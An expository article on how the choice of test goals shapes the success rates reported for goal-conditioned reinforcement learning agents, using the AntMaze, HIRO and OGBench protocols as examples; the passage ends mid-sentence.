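# How the choice of test goals affects what is measured in goal-conditioned policies

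## Goal-conditioned policies and how they are scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Classically, one reward function defines one task, so an agent that has learned to walk to one corner of a room must be trained again to walk to another. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives a goal as part of its input and learns one rule for choosing actions across many goals, so a user can later choose where to send it without further training. The idea dates back at least to Leslie Kaelbling's work in 1993, and researchers have since applied it to walking robots, robot arms and video games.

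Unlike in the classical setting, whoever tests a goal-conditioned agent has to choose its goals. Suppose an agent in a maze reliably reaches every point before the second corner and no point after it. A tester could correctly report a success rate close to 100% by choosing only nearby goals, or zero by choosing only goals at the far end.

### States, actions and goals

At each time step the agent observes a state $s$, which describes its situation, and chooses an action $a$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ also takes a goal $g$ as input, so the agent can act differently in the same state when the goal differs.

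*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) describes the AntMaze environment as archetypal. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", has to walk through a maze to a given point. The state consists of 29 numbers for the position and motion of the body and its joints, while the goal is only a pair of coordinates $(x, y)$. *Navigation with QPHIL* (2024) points out that the policy sets eight torques, one for each joint, rather than choosing an action such as "go left", so it has to solve the walking and the route-finding together.

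Because a goal usually describes only part of a state, the formalism needs a map from each state to the goal it achieves. *Goal-conditioned Offline Reinforcement Learning through State Space Partitioning* (Wang, Jin and Montana, 2023) writes this map as $\phi(s)$. For the ant, $\phi$ keeps only the position. Matthews and colleagues also use goals such as "stand next to a tree", which many states satisfy. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of benchmark tasks, gives the policy a complete target state, including joint positions, although success for the ant depends only on its distance from the goal location.

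The ant won't stop exactly on the goal, so the tester also sets a success radius $\varepsilon$ and counts the goal as reached when $d(\phi(s), g) \le \varepsilon$, where $d$ is a distance. The usual reward is sparse: 1 when the agent is inside that radius and 0 otherwise, with no credit for getting closer. Some researchers use 0 inside and −1 outside, which carries the same information. The radius varies with the task. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 0.5 for the ant's position and 0.1 for a cylinder that a robot has to move.

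The score also depends on when the tester checks for success. In many maze tests, being inside the radius for one instant is enough, so an ant that runs through the goal and into the far wall scores the same as one that stops at the goal. *Direction-Conditioned Policies* therefore separately reports the number of steps spent near the goal. Tests with robot arms are often stricter and require the object to be in place when the episode, a single attempt with a time limit, ends.

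### Where the training goals come from

Training is either online or offline. In online training, the agent learns as it acts in the environment and collects its own experience. In offline training, the agent learns without acting, from a fixed dataset of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions that some other controller produced.

Sparse reward makes both difficult, since an agent that never reaches its goal receives only rewards of 0. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard remedy, hindsight relabelling. Suppose an ant starts at $(0,0)$ and is told to reach $(8,8)$. It walks to $(2,0)$, then to $(4,0)$, then to $(4,3)$, and time runs out. With $(8,8)$ as the goal, every step has a reward of 0. The algorithm then stores the same trajectory a second time with the goal changed to $(4,3)$, so the last step has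 a reward of 1. It can also give the first step the goal $(4,0)$, since the ant got there a little later. Changing the goal afterwards is legitimate because the goal influenced which torques the ant chose but not how those torques, in a given posture, moved its body. The learning algorithm only has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions that the current policy might not have chosen given the new goal.

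Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up an object. Their base algorithm solved none of the three tasks without relabelling, but solved all of them almost perfectly with it. They also compared ways of picking the substitute goals, and found that it worked best to use states from later in the same episode, with four or eight substitutes for each original goal. At four to one, 80% of the goals in the training data are ones the agent happened to achieve, and the other 20% are the goals it was originally given.

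So a list of the instructions given during training doesn't reliably show what the policy was trained on. Our ant now has a rewarded example for $(4,3)$, which nobody requested, but none for the requested goal $(8,8)$. This affects any claim that a test goal was held out, meaning deliberately kept out of training.

### Three distributions of goals

Any experiment on goal-conditioned policies involves at least three probability distributions over goals, and papers often conflate them by calling each one "the goal distribution".

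The collection goal distribution, $p_{\text{collect}}$, describes the goals the agent or controller was given while it gathered the data. Relabelling then produces $p_{\text{train}}$, the distribution of goals used in the training updates. During evaluation, the tester draws goals from the test goal distribution, $p_{\text{test}}$.

Test goals sometimes nearly coincide with the states an agent reaches in training. In the box-pushing task, Andrychowicz and colleagues drew targets uniformly from a square 30 cm across, directly under the gripper, and a box that moves around such a small area will pass through most of it anyway. They overlap much less in a long maze. In *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) scored an ant on goals at the far end of a U-shaped hallway, which an untrained ant never reaches. During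 training, they had the agent ignore those goals at first and aim for places it had already visited, but only rarely. Agents that aimed for the test goals from the outset, with ordinary relabelling, failed. Pitis and colleagues argue that for a truly off-policy learner, the goals behind the data do not matter in themselves, only the states that end up in it, because the learner can attach any goal to any experience. The argument is correct but incomplete, since the distribution of goals pursued during data collection, $p_{\text{collect}}$, still determines where the ant walks, which limits the goals that relabelling can use.

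In offline training, the training goals are chosen separately from the test goals. The OGBench datasets contain only states and actions, so the learning algorithm has to select its own training goals from a mixture of the current state, later states in the same trajectory, and random states from the whole dataset. The test uses five start and goal pairs that Park and colleagues chose in advance. They found that the policy itself usually does best when its training goals come only from later in the same trajectory, even on tasks that require stitching, or joining parts of trajectories that never occurred together in the data. A policy trained this way never sees a start from one trajectory paired with a goal from another, yet it still reaches some such goals. Park and colleagues find this "rather unsatisfying" because it depends on the neural network generalising in a way that nobody designed.

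A tester can also base $p_{\text{test}}$ on the data. One evaluation mode in *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for comparing agents, takes both starts and goals from recorded trajectories, so the choice of test dataset determines the test distribution.

### The score

For a fixed policy and a single goal, there is some probability of success within the time limit $T$:

$$S(\pi, g) = \Pr\big(\exists\, t \le T : d(\phi(s_t), g) \le \varepsilon \,\big|\, \pi, g\big).$$

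The probability covers the random choice of starting state and any chance in the policy or the environment. Taken over all goals, $S$ is the policy's success map; in a maze one could print it as a floor plan, shaded by how often the ant gets to each spot. The number that papers report is an average over that map:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[S(\pi, g)\big].$$

Both formulas follow Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018), who call the average "coverage" in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They take $p_{\text{test}}$ to be uniform over all goals for simplicity, but note that any distribution could be used.

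The policy determines $S$ and the tester determines $p_{\text{test}}$. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) similarly notes that the expected return for a given goal does not depend on how often that goal is drawn. Once training is over, changing the test goals therefore leaves the policy's abilities unchanged but can move $J$ anywhere between the lowest and highest values of $S$. The maze agent from the beginning of this section has $S = 1$ before the second corner and $S = 0$ after it. If the two parts are equally large, it scores 50% on a uniform test. An agent that reaches every point in the maze on half of its attempts also scores 50%, although the two agents are very different for most practical purposes.

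The tester estimates $J$ by running episodes and counting successes. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) uses 100 episodes for each type of goal, which gives a standard error of about five percentage points if the true success rate is 50%. Running more episodes reduces that error but does not widen the set of goals. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the OGBench protocol and runs 750 evaluation episodes per dataset, with 50 attempts on each of five start and goal pairs at each of three points late in training. These episodes give a fairly precise estimate of the average success rate, but only over those five pairs.

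### AntMaze and its datasets

Before 2020, Florensa and colleagues trained a simulated ant in a U-shaped maze and scored it on goals from all over the maze, which is a whole-environment test. Most later work adopted the version in *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. This version has three mazes of increasing size, called umaze, medium and large, and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

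To make the data, Fu and colleagues first trained a policy that could walk to a nearby point. A planner then laid out waypoints through the maze and the policy walked from one to the next. Each dataset holds a million steps. The recipes differ in where the ant started and where the planner sent it:

| Type of dataset | Start during collection | Goal during collection | Goal in the standard test |
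|---|---|---|---|
| umaze (no suffix) | one fixed place | one specific goal | one fixed goal |
| play | hand-picked places | other hand-picked places, not necessarily the test goal | one fixed goal |
| diverse | random | random | one fixed goal |

The last column is the same in every row. Fu and colleagues built D4RL for ordinary offline learning, where a policy has one task and takes no goal as input, so one goal per maze was reasonable. Researchers working on goal-conditioned policies later borrowed the datasets and, as Park and colleagues complain, often kept the single start and goal pair. Keeping that pair means that a policy meant to reach many goals gets a fixed-region test, in which all the goals are in one small area.

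In "antmaze-large-diverse", the word "diverse" describes how the data were collected, not the test goals. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) correctly describes "play" and "diverse" as types of dataset. Other descriptions are looser and differ slightly. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) attributes the diversity to a wider set of start positions, while *DT-JEPA* (2026) attributes it, for the medium maze, to more broadly distributed goals. Fu and colleagues randomised both starts and goals in the data. None of these descriptions is about the evaluation, but a reader who sees a high score beside the word "diverse" in a results table could think that the ant had reached a diverse set of goals. This confusion is still possible in recent work, since *Do We Still Need Reinforcement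 Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) lists all six of the original AntMaze datasets among its benchmarks.

### From tested goals to untested ones

What does a single average success rate entitle an author to say about goals that nobody tested?

When $p_{\text{test}}$ spreads over the whole maze, $J$ alone limits how much of the maze can have a high failure rate. If $J$ is 90%, the average failure rate is 10%, so at most a fifth of the maze can consist of goals that the ant misses at least half the time; a larger share would push the average failure rate above 10%. The tester can estimate $J$ from a random sample of goals instead of trying them all. But $J$ does not show where the often-missed goals are, and they may well be concentrated in one corner.

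The success map's values at goals with zero probability under $p_{\text{test}}$ have no effect on $J$. Drawing conclusions about those goals from the tested ones requires a further assumption about how policies generalise, and Florensa and colleagues are unusual in stating theirs. They assume that a policy trained on enough goals in some area will learn to interpolate to other goals within that area. The assumption does not cover goals outside the area. It is plausible for an open floor but less obviously true of a maze, where two points on either side of a wall may be very close in a straight line but several hundred steps apart by the shortest path.

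Pitis and colleagues' ant visited a wider range of places in training than the ant of the one rival method that also solved the maze. This suggested to them that their ant's policy would perform better if the test goals changed. But they had scored both ants on the same far end of the hallway, and they said they had not tested the idea directly.

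## Testing on one small goal region

Pitis and colleagues scored the ant only at the far end of its maze. This practice goes back at least to HIRO, a method that Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. HIRO is hierarchical, with an upper policy that picks a new subgoal every few steps and a lower policy that sets the joint torques to reach it. The training targets came from all over the maze, but the test used only one of them. Researchers were still using the same test in late 2025.

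### The HIRO protocol

The maze fits in a square 24 units across, which can be divided into a three-by-three grid of cells, each 8 units wide. Solid blocks fill the two cells centred on $(0,8)$ and $(8,8)$, and the other seven cells form a corridor shaped like ⊃. The ant starts at one end of the corridor, $(0,0)$. The other end, $(0,16)$, is only 16 units away in a straight line, but the blocks are in between, so the ant has to walk about 48 units along the corridor to reach it.

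At the start of each training episode, the environment draws a target $(g_x, g_y)$ with both coordinates uniform on $[-4, 20]$. This range covers the whole square, including the blocks, so two in nine training targets lie inside a wall. The ant can still learn from them because the reward is not sparse. At every step it receives minus its straight-line distance to the target,

$$r = -\sqrt{(g_x - x)^2 + (g_y - y)^2},$$

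and the episode lasts 500 steps even if the ant falls over.

Every 50,000 training steps, Nachum and colleagues ran 50 test episodes, always with the target $(0,16)$. An episode succeeded if the ant was within 5 units of the target on the last step. The corridor extends only 4 units to either side of its centre line, so the success region covers about 97% of the last cell, and in effect an ant passes if it ends the episode in that cell.

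HIRO's success rate was 99%, averaged over ten training runs, while none of the earlier methods that Nachum and colleagues adapted for comparison got above 16%. These figures are for the best policy found in 10 million training steps, out of about 200 evaluated at intervals of 50,000 steps. If the same test score was used to pick the best policy, as seems likely, the figures somewhat favour policies that happened to be good at $(0,16)$. But the other methods had the same advantage, and the gap is far too large for this to explain.

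Nachum and colleagues state in their main text that the evaluation measures success at reaching the end of the maze. They were mainly interested in long, difficult tasks rather than a wide range of goals. In two companion tasks, where the ant has to push a block out of its way or into a chasm to make a bridge, the target stayed the same even during training.

### A policy that ignores its goal

Consider an ant that always walks to $(0,16)$, whatever target it receives. This goal-blind policy has learned one route and nothing about following instructions. If it always arrives and stops there, its success map is 1 within 5 units of $(0,16)$ and 0 everywhere else, so its score is just the probability that a test target falls inside that circle:

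$$J(\pi_{\text{blind}}) = \Pr_{g \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big(\lVert g - (0,16) \rVert \le 5\big).$$

On the HIRO test, this probability is 100%.

If the tester instead draws targets uniformly from the training square, the ant behaves the same way but scores only about 12%. The circle has an area of $25\pi \approx 78.5$, but its centre is only 4 units from two edges of the square, so a slice of area $25\arccos(4/5) - 12 \approx 4.1$ sticks out over each of them. That leaves about 70.4 inside the square, which has an area of $24^2 = 576$, so the score is $70.4/576$.

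The 12% also depends on checking for success only at the last step, whereas many maze tests count a success if the ant is inside the radius at any time during the episode. The table gives the goal-blind ant's score under both rules, assuming it walks along the middle of the corridor and stops exactly at $(0,16)$.

| Test targets | Success checked at the last step | Success checked at every step |
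|---|---|---|
| always $(0,16)$ | 100% | 100% |
| $(16,0)$, $(16,16)$ and $(0,16)$, equally often | 33% | 100% |
| uniform over the open corridor | 15% | 99% |
| uniform over the training square | 12% | 83% |

In the right-hand column, the ant gets credit for every target it passes, and with a radius of 5 in a corridor 8 wide it passes nearly all of them. Even a test with targets from the whole corridor would therefore not reveal that the ant always stops in the same place. Adding the two corners as targets wouldn't help either, since both are on the way to the end. If success is checked only at the last step, a few extra targets do reveal this behavior. The ant can then succeed at only one of $k$ well-separated targets, so it scores at most $1/k$, or 50% with two targets.

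The 99% score at $(0,16)$ doesn't show whether HIRO's policy used its target, because an ant that ignored the target and always walked to $(0,16)$ could score the same. Training did give the policy a reason to use the target. The training targets covered the whole square, and an ant that walked to $(0,16)$ when the target was $(16,0)$ would have lost a lot of reward. In the two companion tasks, an ant could have ignored the target without losing any reward.

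### Later hierarchical papers

The test soon became a convention. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up on how to represent subgoals, again drew training targets from all possible points in the maze and reported results on "a single difficult target point", the same one as before. It also introduced two tasks in which the ant has to push a small block, either around a square room or through a ⊃-shaped corridor. Each task used random training targets and a single test target, in the opposite corner of the room or at the end of the corridor. No earlier results existed for these tasks, so the need for comparison with previous work can't explain the choice of a single test target.

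The same paper has an appendix on generalisation between tasks. The researchers froze the state representation learned in the ant's maze and used it to train new policies in a maze with the corridor turned to face another way and in the block-pushing task from the HIRO paper. The new policies did well, which is evidence that the representation carries over between tasks, but this doesn't show how well a policy reaches other targets in the original maze.

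Other groups used the maze to compare hierarchical methods. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues, 2019) compares its method with HIRO in a U-shaped corridor, with the same starting point and the same kind of distance reward.

*Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) still used the target $(0,16)$ and a success radius of 5. Its method, G4RL, builds a graph of the states an agent has visited and uses it to reward subgoals that are easy to reach from the current position. Adding G4RL to four existing hierarchical methods, including HIRO, made them learn faster and end with higher success rates, averaged over 20 runs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the environments, hyperparameters and code of the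 earlier studies, which is a good way to show that G4RL improves a method on the task its designers used. Showing that G4RL helps an ant reach goals in general would require testing other targets.

Zhang and colleagues also used a sparse-reward version of the maze, 20 units across, with a single goal at $(2,9)$ and a success radius of 1. A goal-blind policy that walked to $(2,9)$ would again score 100%, even though the success region covers less than 1% of a 20-by-20 square. A smaller radius requires the ant to stop closer to the goal, but the test still doesn't show whether the ant would go elsewhere if given a different goal.

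### The D4RL test

Researchers in offline learning used a similar test when they borrowed D4RL's single start and goal. The start is at the bottom left of the maze and the goal is at the top right, as Clinton and Lieck (2024) explain in *Planning Transformer*. Their policy is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It receives the goal as a pair of coordinates, predicts a plan of ten future points, and chooses actions with that plan as part of its input. On the large maze it scored 82.3 out of 100, averaged over three training runs with 100 test episodes each.

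In an appendix, Clinton and Lieck say this arrangement gives better results than randomly chosen goals would, "due to a bias of the ant to reach the top right corner". They kept the standard test anyway, for consistency with other work. They give no numbers for random goals and do not describe how they made the comparison, so readers cannot tell how large the difference is or whether other methods share the bias.

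The ant's better performance at the top right corner is still informative, because distance alone should have made that corner harder to reach than random goals. The corner is about as far from the start as a goal can be, while a random goal is often much closer. The ant may have learned to go to the corner partly out of habit, a possible case of goal misgeneralisation. Another possible explanation is that random goals might include dead ends that the recorded trajectories seldom visit, where the ant could fail even if it were trying to follow its instructions.

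Some of the policies in Clinton and Lieck's comparison are goal-blind by design. One is implicit Q-learning (IQL), an ordinary offline method, which scores 70.0 in their results table on the medium maze with "diverse" data. The Waypoint Transformer, a goal-conditioned method, scores 66.7 on the same dataset. The difference is well within the spread between training runs, so these real policies illustrate the point of the HIRO calculation that a policy that could not follow a new instruction can do as well on this test as one that receives the goal. On the large maze, the Waypoint Transformer leads IQL by 72.0 to 47.5, but a single-goal test can't show whether that lead comes from using the goal or from learning the one route better.

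The same difficulty affects comparisons between versions of the same method. Clinton and Lieck tried several ways of giving the goal to their transformer. On the large maze, absolute coordinates scored 69.9, coordinates relative to the ant scored 75.2, and absolute coordinates plus the ant's starting position scored 82.3. They suggest that relative goals help the model generalise but make its plans less accurate. The scores show which encoding worked best for the journey from one corner to the other, but the ranking could be different for goals elsewhere in the maze.

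### The case for one hard goal

Testing on a single distant goal is useful partly because the goal is difficult in a way that most random goals are not. In the HIRO maze, the straight-line distance to $(0,16)$ is 16 at the start and rises to almost 23 by the first corner, so the ant has to accept a falling reward for a long stretch before the reward improves. An ant that greedily tries to get closer walks into the blocks and stays there. An ant can also score on random targets without learning anything. By the same calculation as for the goal-blind policy, an ant that stands still at $(0,0)$ scores 12% on targets drawn from the whole square, but zero on the target at $(0,16)$. The fixed target is therefore a clearer test of whether an algorithm can discover and carry out a long sequence of movements.

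Testing on a single goal also takes fewer steps. HIRO trains for 50,000 steps between evaluations, and 50 test episodes of 500 steps add half as many again, or 25,000. Running 50 episodes in each of the seven open cells would add 175,000, more than three times the training between evaluations. This is a reasonable argument for tracking progress on one goal during training. It is much weaker for the final result, because testing all seven cells once, after training, would add less than 2% to a run of 10 million steps.

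Researchers say they keep an inherited test so that readers can compare new results with earlier ones. Clinton and Lieck gave this reason, as did Zhang and colleagues. If every group picked its own goals, differences between papers could come from the goals rather than the methods. But researchers can report the old score for comparison alongside a second score on other goals.

Testing on a single goal is correct for users who care only about that goal. *A Single Goal Is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2025) gives the example of a chemist who wants to synthesise one particular molecule and has no use for an agent that can also make easier ones.

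Liu and colleagues also used the single goal in training. In three of their tasks, a simulated robot arm had to move a block between bins, put a lid on a box or insert a peg into a hole. In the fourth, a point had to travel through a spiral maze. The goals were so hard that a random policy never reached them in 600,000 episodes of each arm task and 400,000 of the maze. Agents facing such goals usually practise on easier ones first, but Liu and colleagues gave theirs the same hard goal in every training episode. It first reached that goal after roughly 3,200 to 15,900 attempts, depending on the task. When tested on the hard goal, it did considerably better in all four tasks than an agent trained on a mixture of easy, medium and hard goals that people had chosen.

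The title is a little misleading, because only $p_{\text{collect}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ consist of a single goal. The algorithm still updates the policy on many goals, taken from states the agent later reached, so $p_{\text{train}}$ is broad. In the block-moving task, updating the policy on the hard goal alone made it worse. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the method does not succeed by overfitting to that goal.

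The result differs from that of Pitis and colleagues, whose agents failed when they aimed for the test goals from the outset. The learning algorithm probably explains the difference. Liu and colleagues used contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to distinguish states that followed an action from states drawn at random. When they tried the same single-goal training with a standard algorithm and hindsight relabelling, the agent rarely reached the goal, which is consistent with Pitis and colleagues' result. Liu and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why the contrastive version explores so well.

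These experiments are good evidence about exploration, since no agent could have reached such goals by luck, but they don't show that practising on one goal is the best way to train a policy for many goals. The agent that practised on easy and medium goals received no credit for reaching them, and it might well have won a test that included them. Liu and colleagues also tested robustness by moving the peg or the lid by up to 5 cm along each axis, and the single-goal agent did better in three of four comparisons. However, those tests kept the goal the same.

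*Exploring the Edges of Latent State Clusters for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, by Duan, Cui and Zhu (2024), shows how a focus on hard goals can narrow a test. The paper introduces CE², a method that sends the agent to the edges of the regions it already knows and has it explore from there. The agent receives no test goals during training, so it cannot practise reaching them. In the ant maze, earlier work on a rival method, PEG, had tested goals both in the central hallway and in a room at the top left, far from the start. Duan and colleagues kept only the four most difficult goals, all in that room. In a block-stacking task, the PEG test had three easy, six medium and six hard goals, and they kept only the six hard ones. For a two-legged walker, they increased the number of goals from four to twelve, but the nearest new goal is 13 units from the start and the farthest old one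 was 12, so this test also lost all its easier goals.

CE² clearly outperformed its rivals on the ant's four goals. This supports the main claim about CE², that it explores more efficiently, because the ant can't reach the far room without first finding its way through the hallways. But Duan and colleagues also describe a successful agent as one that can "navigate to a wide range of previously unknown goal states", and four goals in one room are a poor sample of a wide range. The new test shows that the ant can cross the central hallway but, unlike the earlier test, doesn't measure whether it would stop there if that were the goal.

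## Drawing test goals from the whole environment

Instead of using four goals in one room, a test can draw goals uniformly from the whole maze. This can expose problems that a fixed-region test misses, such as a policy that ignores its goal. Uniform sampling still requires choosing a set of goals to sample from, and researchers have used several different sets.

### What "uniform" can mean

In the HIRO maze, walls fill two of the nine equal blocks, or 22% of the bounding square. Suppose the ant's body keeps its centre at least 1 unit from every wall and the success radius is 0.5. The table gives the score of a perfect ant, one that reaches every goal its body allows.

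| Test goals uniform over | Score of a perfect ant |
|---|---|
| the bounding square, walls included | 67% |
| the open floor | 86% |
| the centres of the seven open cells | 100% |
| the positions the ant can reach | 100% |
| the positions recorded in a dataset | 100% |

In the first row, the ant loses 22 percentage points to goals inside the blocks and another 11 to goals too close to a wall for it to get within 0.5 units. With HIRO's radius of 5, every row would be 100%, because every point inside the blocks is within 5 units of a position the ant's centre can occupy.

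Unreachable goals multiply every method's score by the same factor, so they don't change the ranking. But they make a single score hard to interpret, since 67% could be a perfect ant's score on one test and a mediocre ant's on another. Florensa and colleagues used a 6-by-6-metre U-shaped maze in the middle of a 10-by-10-metre state space. Even a perfect ant would have scored at most 36% on goals from the whole space, so they placed their test goals on a uniform grid inside the maze.

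The problem gets much worse as goals gain dimensions. Florensa and colleagues also trained a point to move inside a box that was 10 units wide in every dimension. In two dimensions, the point could reach 20% of the box. Each further dimension multiplied that share by 0.06, because the point could move only 0.3 units either way in it. They report a share of 0.023% in six dimensions, but the measurements they list imply about 0.0003%. With either figure, almost all test goals drawn from the whole box would be impossible to reach.

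Placing test goals only at cell centres keeps them away from walls but leaves most of the floor untested. In the HIRO maze, circles of radius 0.5 around the seven centres cover only 1.2% of the open floor, so an ant that gets stuck whenever its goal is near a wall could still score 100%. Some researchers add noise to the centres. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) picks a random cell for each training goal in its maze and moves the goal by up to 0.25 units along each axis. In cells as wide as HIRO's, these goals would still all be near the middle.

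Recorded positions have a different drawback, because a uniform draw from them favours the places where the agent spent the most time. Suppose a dataset contains equally many walks from $(0,0)$ to each of the seven cells, with equal time in every cell along the way. Every walk includes the first cell but only one in seven reaches the last, so the first cell supplies 25% of the recorded positions and the last less than 4%. An ant that can reach only the first four cells would score 57% if every cell were equally likely to be the goal, but 79% on goals drawn from this dataset.

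Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020), in *GRIMGEP*, describe the same bias towards the starting position in an agent's own history. Their agent receives its goals as images, and drawing uniformly from all images would not work because a random image is very unlikely to show a view that exists in the environment. They instead test the agent on a fixed set of 20 images that covers every object in three rooms except a television.

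### Success coverage

Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, define a score that counts only valid goals, meaning those that the agent could reach. If $\mathcal{G}^*$ is the set of valid goals and $\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{G}^*)$ is its volume, or its area in a flat maze, then the success coverage of a policy is

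$$S_{\text{cov}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{G}^*)} \int_{\mathcal{G}^*} \Pr(\pi \text{ achieves } g)\, dg.$$

This is the average $J(\pi)$ with $p_{\text{test}}$ uniform over the valid goals, whereas Florensa and colleagues define coverage as an average over all goals. Castanet and colleagues mention that an earlier paper called the same quantity "competence".

Testing every possible goal is impossible, so Castanet and colleagues divide the valid area with a regular grid, draw 30 goals uniformly inside each part, and average the results. This is a form of stratified sampling, which means dividing a population into groups and sampling each one separately. It ensures that every part is tested, and the average is usually more precise than if the same number of goals were drawn from the whole area at once. Suppose an ant reaches every goal in six of the seven HIRO cells and none in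 the seventh, so its true score is about 86%. If 210 goals are drawn at random from the whole corridor, the number that land in the seventh cell varies, which gives the score a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. Drawing 30 goals from each cell gives the true score every time.

The estimate for any one part is much rougher. With 30 goals and one attempt at each, the standard error can be as high as 9 points. The parts also need equal valid areas for a plain average to match the integral. If a wall fills half of one part, 30 goals there count twice as much per unit of area as 30 goals in an open part. The tester can correct this by weighting each part's success rate $\hat{S}_k$ by its valid area $A_k$:

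$$\hat{S}_{\text{cov}} = \sum_k \frac{A_k}{\sum_j A_j}\, \hat{S}_k.$$

State coverage, unlike success coverage, measures exploration. *TLDR* (Bae, Park and Lee, 2024) divides the floor into squares 1 unit wide and counts how many the agent enters at any time during training. An agent can enter a square by accident without being able to return on request. Castanet and colleagues saw this difference when they compared their method with that of Pitis and colleagues, which sends the agent to places it has rarely visited. The Pitis method discovered all the valid goals, but its success coverage stopped rising in almost all environments. Castanet and colleagues attribute this to the agent having no reason to go back and practise at places it had reached but not mastered.

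### Deciding which goals are valid

Whether a goal is valid can depend on where the agent starts. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) calls a goal reachable from a state if some policy gets there in bounded expected time. In its example, an agent starts each episode in one of two unconnected rooms, so it cannot reach any goal in the other room. Some of its test environments also have one-way squares, which can trap the agent in a room it enters by accident. A tester who draws starts and goals independently in such environments will produce impossible pairs. The tester can avoid this by drawing the start first, then drawing a goal from the states reachable from it.

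Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) adapted several OGBench environments in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*. In the medium ant maze, the ant always starts in the bottom-left corner, and the goals are the centres of the other 25 free cells. A second maze contains teleporters that send the agent to a random exit. There they use 41 goals, leaving out the two teleporter entrances, where the agent can't stay, and a walled-off pocket that the agent can enter only through a chance teleport and can never leave.

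*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects whole mazes instead of single goals. It generates 8-by-8 grids in which each square is a wall with probability 0.2, discards any maze with an empty square the agent can't reach, and then places the agent and the goal on random empty squares. Every goal is therefore reachable, but the mazes have fewer walls on average than they would without this filter, because extra walls make it more likely that some square is cut off.

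In all these cases, the rules come from the environment and are the same for every agent. It would be a mistake to call a goal invalid because a particular agent never reached it, since an agent that explored and mastered only half of a maze would then score 100%. Castanet and colleagues choose training goals by estimating validity from the states their agent has visited, but they use the true set of valid goals for the test.

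Randomness in the environment can also make a goal unsuitable. In the rooms that Kovač and colleagues used, the television shows random pictures from a collection of 50,000. The agent can switch it on but can't choose the picture, so matching a goal image with a particular picture on the screen would depend mostly on luck.

### Position or full body pose

When a goal is only a position, "uniform" naturally means that equal areas of floor get equal probability. A full body pose has no such natural measure. In a humanoid robot maze example from *Transitive RL* (2025), a complete goal state has 69 numbers, only two of which give the robot's position. If a tester drew all 69 at random, almost every result would be an impossible posture, for the same reason that almost every point in Florensa and colleagues' six-dimensional box was out of reach.

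Bae and colleagues draw only the position at random. For an ant on an open plane, they choose $x$ and $y$ from $[-50, 50]^2$ and copy the remaining numbers from the robot's posture at the start of an episode, so all the test goals have the same posture. Because the plane has no walls, the size of the square is also an arbitrary choice, and it affects the result. They report the average distance between the goal and the ant's final position. An ant that stood still at the centre of this square would score about 38 units, compared with 19 in a square half as wide.

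In Bae and colleagues' ant mazes, as in OGBench, the policy receives a full pose as its goal, but only the position counts towards success, so the policy has to learn which numbers matter. *Transitive RL* mostly avoids this difficulty by using versions of the tasks that give the policy only the relevant coordinates, which the paper calls an "oracle" representation. Scores with oracle and full-state goals therefore come from different tasks, even if the goal positions are identical.

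Sometimes the goal coordinates describe an object rather than the robot. In one task in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, an ant has to move a ball to a goal position. Spreading these goals evenly over the floor tests where the ant can put the ball, and the ant itself can end up anywhere.

If success should depend on posture, recorded states are a good source of goals, since the robot's body has been in each of them. To avoid favouring the places where the robot spent the most time, the tester can first pick a cell at random and then a recorded state from that cell.

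### What the average leaves out

Under uniform sampling, a place counts in proportion to its area, which may have little to do with its importance to a user. Suppose the last cell of the HIRO maze contains a charging dock 1 unit square, and that a policy has the following success rates:

| Part of the maze | Share of the open floor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| first four cells | 57.1% | 95% |
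| last three cells, without the dock | 42.6% | 70% |
| charging dock | 0.2% | 10% |

The policy's score on the open floor is 84%. If an engineer completely fixed the policy's behaviour at the dock, the score would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, far less than the random error of a normal test. A test with 100 random goals has an 80% chance of leaving out the dock. But if half of the robot's real trips ended at the dock, only 47% of all its trips would succeed.

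The tester can fix this by treating the dock as a separate stratum. With 100 attempts there, the tester would measure the 10% success rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Publishing the three rates separately would also let readers weight them to suit their own use, instead of using the weights set by the floor plan. Different weights can change which of two methods scores higher.

Easy goals near the start can raise the average as well, especially when the success radius is large. On goals from the open corridor, the ant that stands still at $(0,0)$ scores 15% with a radius of 5 but only about 0.2% with a radius of 0.5. Many testers therefore remove goals that are too close to the start, but their cut-offs vary a lot:

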